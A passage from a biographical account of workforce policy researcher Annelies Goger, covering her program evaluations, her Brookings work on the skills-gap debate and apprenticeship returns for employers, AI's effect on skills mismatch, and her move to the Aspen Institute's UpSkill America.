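2. They matched funded companies to similar unfunded ones by age, industry, region, and average employment and sales from 2013 to 2015. Some analyses also matched on whether employment had been rising or falling in those years.
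3. They compared employment and sales in the two groups in 2019, after adjusting for remaining differences.

Funded companies had 22% more employees at the site that received the money, with a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 37%. They had 30% more employees overall, a less precise estimate, and 47% higher sales, with an interval of 12% to 81%. All three differences were statistically significant. The results varied a great deal by company size:

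| Employees before funding | Estimated effect on employment | Estimated effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1–18 | Negative | Negative, not statistically significant |
| 19–50 | About 40% | About 40% |
| 51–100 | Positive but smaller | Positive but smaller |
| 101 or more | Small, not statistically significant | Small, not statistically significant |

Employment at companies ten years old or younger also fell relative to their matches. Negoita and Goger suggested that very small companies might struggle to pay for training upfront and wait for reimbursement. Large companies had many other sources of training money, so the panel's contribution may have made little difference to them.

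The main threat to a causal reading is that companies may have applied for training money because they were already growing. Some of the study's evidence supports this. Employers described using the money during major upgrades and expansions, and the interviews suggested that small and mid-sized companies often built up their training as they "entered a growth spurt." Matching could not fully correct for this because the data stopped in 2015. If a company began expanding in 2016 and applied for funding in 2017, the analysis could have counted its earlier growth as an effect of training.

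The size of the estimates is another reason for doubt. The panel approved an average of $80.7 million a year from 2012 to 2017 for about 62,000 to just over 100,000 trainees, or roughly $1,000 each. It is hard to believe that such a small subsidy raised the average company's sales by almost half. The funded companies also started out much larger than those in the comparison pool, and the researchers sometimes had to remove the largest ones to get a good match. Dun & Bradstreet had estimated some of the employment and sales figures.

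Negoita and Goger called their results "compelling evidence" that the state's investment benefited companies and workers. "Promising" would be a better word, especially for the benefits to workers, because the impact study did not measure their pay or promotion. An earlier evaluation, which used a different method, also found that the program increased employment, by about 15%. The interviews make it plausible that the program suited mid-sized companies better than very small ones, but mid-sized companies that were already expanding would produce the same pattern.

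Negoita and Goger ended the paper by recommending separate rules and funding arrangements for companies of different sizes, more outreach to industries that employ women, and a single place where employers could learn about public support for training. They also questioned whether subsidizing very large companies was a good use of public money.

### From evaluating programs to proposing changes

While working on these evaluations, Goger began speaking about the workforce system as a whole. In March 2018 she joined the panel "The Public Workforce System and the Future of Work: Tools for Change" at the National Association of Workforce Boards' annual forum. Two months later she and K. Wolff presented "The Future of Work: Is the Public Workforce System Ready?" at Code for America, a nonprofit that helps governments improve their digital services. In July she co-organized a panel on the Bay Area's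 gig economy for SPUR, a San Francisco urban policy organization.

The agency that commissions an evaluation usually decides which program to study and which questions matter. In her talks, Goger could instead start from changes in the labor market and consider whether job centers, training programs and local boards were prepared for them. Her audiences included people who ran parts of that system. In January 2019 she took part in a presentation to workforce and education leaders in Silicon Valley on "a new kind of network," and that June she joined a panel on technology apprenticeships as a way to hire a more diverse workforce.

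Goger and S. E. Thottathil edited *Institutions as Conscious Food Consumers* (2018), a book on how institutions can use their food purchasing to change the food system. In this work, Goger returned briefly to the power of large buyers, a central subject of her doctorate.

She left Social Policy Research Associates in August 2019 and the next month joined Brookings, where developing and promoting policy proposals became a main part of her job.

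## Brookings Metro and the move to the Aspen Institute, 2019 to 2026

Goger joined Brookings Metro, the Brookings Institution's program on cities and regions, on a two-year David M. Rubenstein Fellowship. When it ended in September 2021, she stayed on as a fellow. According to her 2023 curriculum vitae, which describes the two posts together, she wrote for Congress, workforce agencies, businesses and the general public, presented her research to officials and the media, and raised money for new projects.

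### From separate programs to a system

In the Brookings interview that introduced her, Goger described two connected problems. The economy offered many poor, low-paid jobs, and a few large firms were gaining control of many supply chains. The institutions that might help people cope were weak because the US paid for education and training through many uncoordinated, underfunded programs. She chose to work mainly on the institutions.

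Goger thought policymakers too often picked a target population and designed a program for it. She wanted a connected system in which someone could start an insurance apprenticeship in high school, change their mind, and go to college with that work experience. To connect it, she proposed a qualifications framework, a common scale of levels that lets people compare credentials from school, college and work. Each state could still decide which organizations did what, but a worker or employer who moved to another state would not have to start over.

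Goger also wanted to borrow human-centered design from the technology industry, which meant starting from the user's experience. Her examples of users were an older worker who had just lost a job and a person coming home from prison. She thought the existing system confused nearly everyone who tried to use it, including employers.

The pandemic began six months into Goger's fellowship, and she shifted her work toward people who had suddenly lost their jobs. In 2020 she wrote with Tracy Hadden Loh and C. George about how to fix unemployment insurance, and alone about how cities could turn mass layoffs into opportunities for better jobs. Congress had added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until the end of July. In a CNN op-ed that month, Goger warned that letting the payment expire could devastate the economy. In 2021 she and Janey McDermott published a report on how better digital systems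 could improve the government's response to the next unemployment crisis.

### The opportunity gap

In September 2020 Goger and L. Jackson published a Brookings commentary, *The labor market doesn't have a 'skills gap'*. The country had 11.5 million fewer jobs that August than in February, yet many business leaders still said that vacancies went unfilled because workers lacked the skills employers needed. Goger and Jackson objected to the usual remedy for this "skills gap", in which a motivated person takes a short course and then finds a job. They argued that this works only if employers judge all candidates fairly, and that bias in hiring prevents this. They also argued that racial segregation and closed professional networks keep many Black, Latino and Indigenous workers from ever competing for good jobs.

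Goger and Jackson called their alternative diagnosis an opportunity gap, meaning that people lack chances to gain skills and experience and to have employers recognize them. They drew some of their evidence from the public workforce system. People who left its main program for adults in early 2019 had median earnings equivalent to $23,333 a year. The figure was $30,780 for Asian American men and $18,368 for Black women. The most common industry for job placements was "employment services," and at least three-quarters of those jobs were with temporary staffing agencies. Goger and Jackson blamed low funding and short-term performance measures, which encouraged staff to train people for jobs that were easy to fill, whether or not the jobs paid well or suited them.

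These figures show that the program often led to poor jobs, but not why. Participants might have earned little because employers overlooked them, because they had few skills, or because the training was too short to help.

The technology industry provided a more direct comparison. Black and Latino people made up 20% of computer science graduates but 10% of the technology workforce and 2% of the founders of startups with venture capital. A lack of qualifications could not easily explain these gaps. The comparison somewhat overstates the problem if recent graduates are more diverse than older ones, because the workforce includes people who graduated decades ago.

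Goger and Jackson wanted employers and government to share the cost of developing workers' skills throughout their careers. They also called for career guidance, child care, mentoring, fairer hiring, first jobs in new fields and stronger labor protections.

### The case for a real shortage

Craig (2019) had argued the opposite in *America's Skills Gap*, written for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank. Seven million US jobs were unfilled at the start of 2019, employers consistently reported trouble finding qualified people, and Craig thought colleges were making the problem worse by preparing graduates badly for work. The vacancy count alone is weak evidence, because some jobs are always open as people change employers and others stay open because the pay is too low.

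Employers who spend their own money on training provide better evidence. *Building an Evidence Base for the Business Case for Apprenticeships* (Goger, Dec and Schribman, 2026) describes an Oregon manufacturer that calculated that it lost money on apprentices during their training but kept hiring them because it could not otherwise find the workforce it needed. The company would have had little reason to accept that loss if enough trained workers had been available locally.

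Goger replies that the phrase "skills gap" hides the causes of such shortages. The Kenan Institute, a business research institute at the University of North Carolina, made the skills gap its theme for 2025 and named Goger a Distinguished Fellow that year. In its *Q&A with Annelies Goger* (August 2025), she said employers used to post a vacancy and wait for suitable applicants, but that this became harder as the labor market tightened, the population aged, immigration fell and technology changed. She called the skills gap "a very superficial way to understand the problem" because it treats candidates as deficient. She thinks more chances to learn at work would bring what people know closer to what employers want.

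The Roosevelt Institute (2020) supported part of this argument, concluding that policy choices and economic conditions, not a skills gap, cause most American income inequality. But this finding doesn't rule out a shortage of skilled workers, such as electricians, because an economy can have such a shortage even if its unequal pay has other causes.

Goger and Jackson wrote that the US had underinvested in teaching critical thinking and digital skills, so they did not deny that some skills were scarce. They disagreed with Craig largely about who was responsible. He blamed colleges, while they also blamed employers, who recruited narrowly and expected workers to pay for their own training. The technology figures support Goger and Jackson on recruitment, but the Oregon case suggests that fairer hiring alone would not fill every vacancy.

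### Earn-and-learn, prison reentry and digital records

Goger next worked on earn-and-learn training, such as apprenticeships, in which learners are paid for work while they study. This helps people who can't afford to stop earning and gives them the experience employers ask for. She wrote a 2020 policy paper on the subject, *Desegregating work and learning through earn-and-learn models*, and a 2021 guide to apprenticeships for employers. With D. Harding and H. Henderson, she also wrote the chapter on prisoner reentry in a 2021 book on criminal justice from Brookings and the American Enterprise Institute.

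*Going digital*, a 2022 report with six co-authors, covered learning and employment records. These are digital records of a person's education, credentials and work experience that the person can share with employers. In the Kenan Institute interview, Goger said that about two-thirds of Americans have no college degree and that employers can't easily tell which of them would suit a job. Requiring a degree quickly shortens the list of applicants, she said, so any alternative has to be just as simple. She also wanted every credential provider to report what happened to the people it trained.

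A digital record could help employers who overlook good candidates because they lack information about them. It would do much less about the bias and closed networks that Goger and Jackson described in 2020, since employers can still discriminate after reading an applicant's record.

By 2023 Goger was on the steering committee of a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project to map the organizations working on these records. She was also advising a new nonprofit for a US qualifications framework.

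Her later work put more emphasis on employers. *How US employers and educators can build a more nimble education system* (Goger, 2024), written with several co-authors, described a "growing chasm" between education and the labor market. As a first step, it called for giving employers the incentives and power to take a larger part in education.

### Do apprenticeships pay for employers?

Employers who have never hired apprentices usually ask first what return they can expect. For the 2026 report, Goger and colleagues reviewed existing studies and conducted 23 interviews. Fourteen were with researchers and practitioners, including four Swiss academics, according to a methodological appendix from Brookings (2026), and the other nine were with employers.

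An employer's main costs are the apprentice's wages and supervisors' time. The main direct benefit is the apprentice's work, which researchers usually value by asking the employer to compare the apprentice with a fully qualified worker. For example, if a qualified worker earns $30 an hour and the apprentice is 60% as productive, the apprentice's work is worth $18 an hour. In the table below, a return of $1 for each dollar invested means the employer broke even.

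| Study | Employers | Return at completion | Later return | When employers broke even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal grant program | 68 | Net loss | Median $1.44 after five years | 38% at completion, 68% within five years |
| Kansas | 18 | Roughly even | Median $1.06 after one year, $2.49 after five | 56% at completion, 67% within five years |
| North Carolina | 42 | Median $1.74 | Not reported | 86% at completion, 94% within two years |
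| South Carolina, adults | 121 | Net loss | Average $1.32 at five years | About five years after hiring |
| South Carolina, youth | 43 | Net loss | Average $1.37 at four years | About four years after hiring |

The studies are hard to compare. The federal study included indirect benefits, such as lower turnover, while the state studies counted only direct ones. Even so, far fewer employers in the federal study had broken even at completion than in North Carolina. In Kansas, the rise from 56% to 67% represents two companies.

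Goger and colleagues concluded that an average return on apprenticeships is of little use to an individual employer. One reason is that Americans use "apprenticeship" for both a six-month program and a four-year one. Returns also depend on the occupation, because beginners who could injure someone or damage expensive machines may spend their first year in a safe setting where they produce almost nothing. Goger and colleagues advised employers to ask under what conditions apprenticeships would pay for them, and advised funders against paying for more studies that produce a single headline figure.

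Goger and colleagues turned for guidance on those conditions to Switzerland, which has surveyed employers since 2000 about the costs and benefits of training apprentices. About two-thirds of Swiss firms that train apprentices at least break even before the training ends. Some firms put apprentices to productive work quickly, while others accept a loss during training because recruiting skilled workers would cost them more. A firm that breaks even early also has less to fear from competitors hiring away its graduates.

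In the report, Goger and colleagues suggested that US programs test longer apprenticeships, more time in the workplace, and classroom teaching concentrated early on. These changes can help employers because apprentices eventually produce more than they cost. But they could also keep apprentices on training wages for longer, and Goger and colleagues acknowledged that programs have to work for apprentices too.

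The report's caution about averages is well founded, but its description of US apprenticeships as "starkly underutilized" is less cautious. Only about 20% of employers respond to surveys of this kind, and those who do may have had better experiences. As the report pointed out, few studies have calculated what employers would have gained by hiring another way. Without that comparison, a positive return doesn't show that an apprenticeship was the best choice. *The Return on Investment (ROI) to Employers from Registered Apprenticeships*, which the U.S. Department of Labor released in April 2026, also described information on employers' returns as scarce.

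### Experience, classroom costs and national standards

In the Kenan Institute interview, Goger added an "experience gap" to her diagnosis. Young people who never see inside a workplace choose careers based on what their relatives and friends do, so differences in wealth pass from one generation to the next. Paid apprenticeships in high school could widen their choices. One former apprentice, Jubei Brown-Weaver, was bored in physics class before working in cybersecurity, but came back understanding why the lessons mattered.

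She said the main financial obstacle was classroom instruction. The US has no permanent national funding for it, so either the employer pays or a community college must find a grant. Some places have partial solutions. California funds community colleges to teach apprentices, and in South Carolina small companies share a class that none of them could fill alone. Trident Technical College in Charleston brings together three to ten employers for each of its 13 to 15 apprenticeship occupations.

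Goger also wanted national occupational standards, although she joked that the country was "kind of allergic" to the word. In Switzerland, an industry association defines the training for each occupation and writes and runs the exams, so employers know what a qualification means. Indiana has begun copying this model through the Indiana Career Apprenticeship Pathway and had six industry talent associations by August 2025. Goger said it was too early to know whether the model would work there. Swiss employers and associations have decades of practice with it.

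In *How to Build Quality Apprenticeship Programs*, the center-left think tank Third Way found that differences between federal and state registration slow approvals and confuse employers. Standards could reduce some of that confusion. Third Way also identified clear pay increases tied to skills as a strong predictor of whether apprentices finish, though the pay scale might not be the cause, since well-run programs may also have good supervision. Still, the finding is a useful check on advice about employers' returns, because holding wages down to save money could lead more apprentices to quit.

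Goger's hope that people could combine apprenticeship with college has some support, mostly from individual cases. In Brookings' *Apprenticeships can supercharge career opportunities for youth*, two former youth apprentices said the experience had helped them decide about college, and both went. The Charleston youth program gives high school students college credit and scholarships for their classes. But Americans typically start an apprenticeship at 28 or 29, often after something else hasn't worked out, so most start too late to benefit from a program like Charleston's.

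### AI and skill mismatch

In the same interview with the Kenan Institute, Goger said AI could change every role in every industry, and that job descriptions might look very different in five years. "We've had skill mismatch in the past but not at this level," she said. She expected everyone to have to learn something new.

Goger already preferred "skills mismatch" to "skills gap," though the two can seem to mean the same thing. Local officials had complained of a "job/skills mismatch" when she studied rural job centers in 2004. In an April 2025 talk, she suggested speaking of a skills mismatch or an opportunity gap because "deficit language" blames people for the failings of institutions, according to the Luther Hodges Scholars Program's *Rethinking the "Skills Gap" with Annelies Goger* (2025). If AI changes most jobs, well-connected graduates will need new skills too, and schools and employers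 will have to adapt. That is consistent with her criticism, but it also partly supports Craig's view, since some jobs may stay open simply because few people have learned to do them yet.

Goger's other work from 2025 treated AI as a reason to fix older problems. *A Blueprint for Developing Economic Opportunity for All Youth* (Amin, Goger and Yancey, 2025) drew on interviews with 21 leaders of state agencies, local workforce boards, colleges and training organizations. A Brookings article based on those interviews, *To prepare young people for the AI workplace, focus on the fundamentals*, argued that young people's main barriers were unequal access to career information and a lack of early work experience, and that AI made both more urgent. It advised funders to support mentoring, paid work experience and cooperation between local organizations, and to avoid designing new programs around predictions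 about AI. The leaders were well placed to describe what young people needed, but less so to judge how AI would affect hiring.

That effect matters for Goger's proposals, because apprentices need employers willing to take on beginners. Work Shift reported in 2026 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers. The researcher Rachel Lipson judged the evidence on AI's role inconclusive, and argued that countries would not regret fixing long-standing weaknesses in how education leads to work. Goger's approach rests on much the same reasoning. But if employers cut entry-level jobs, apprenticeships will become more valuable to young people and harder to find.

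### UpSkill America

UpSkill America, where Goger later became director of research, encourages employers to support their workers' education and training. The Aspen Institute was advertising the post by October 2025. The director would join a small team, lead research on employer-supported education, and work closely with the initiative's senior director.

Goger's Brookings profile still listed her as a fellow in January 2026, when the apprenticeship report came out. By August, Brookings Metro's *Experts and Staff* page no longer included her. Her conference biography does not give her start date at Aspen or her reason for leaving Brookings. It describes her recent work as expanding apprenticeships, improving labor market information and encouraging employers to invest in their workers.

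UpSkill America's interests overlap with Goger's earlier work. A post on the Aspen Institute's *UpSkill America* page calls for replacing outdated credentials and paper-based processes with a more transparent system based on skills and data. In a November 2025 guide for employers, the Aspen Institute (2025) warned that companies that use AI only for efficiency will "hollow out their capability base," and urged them to invest in workers as well as technology.
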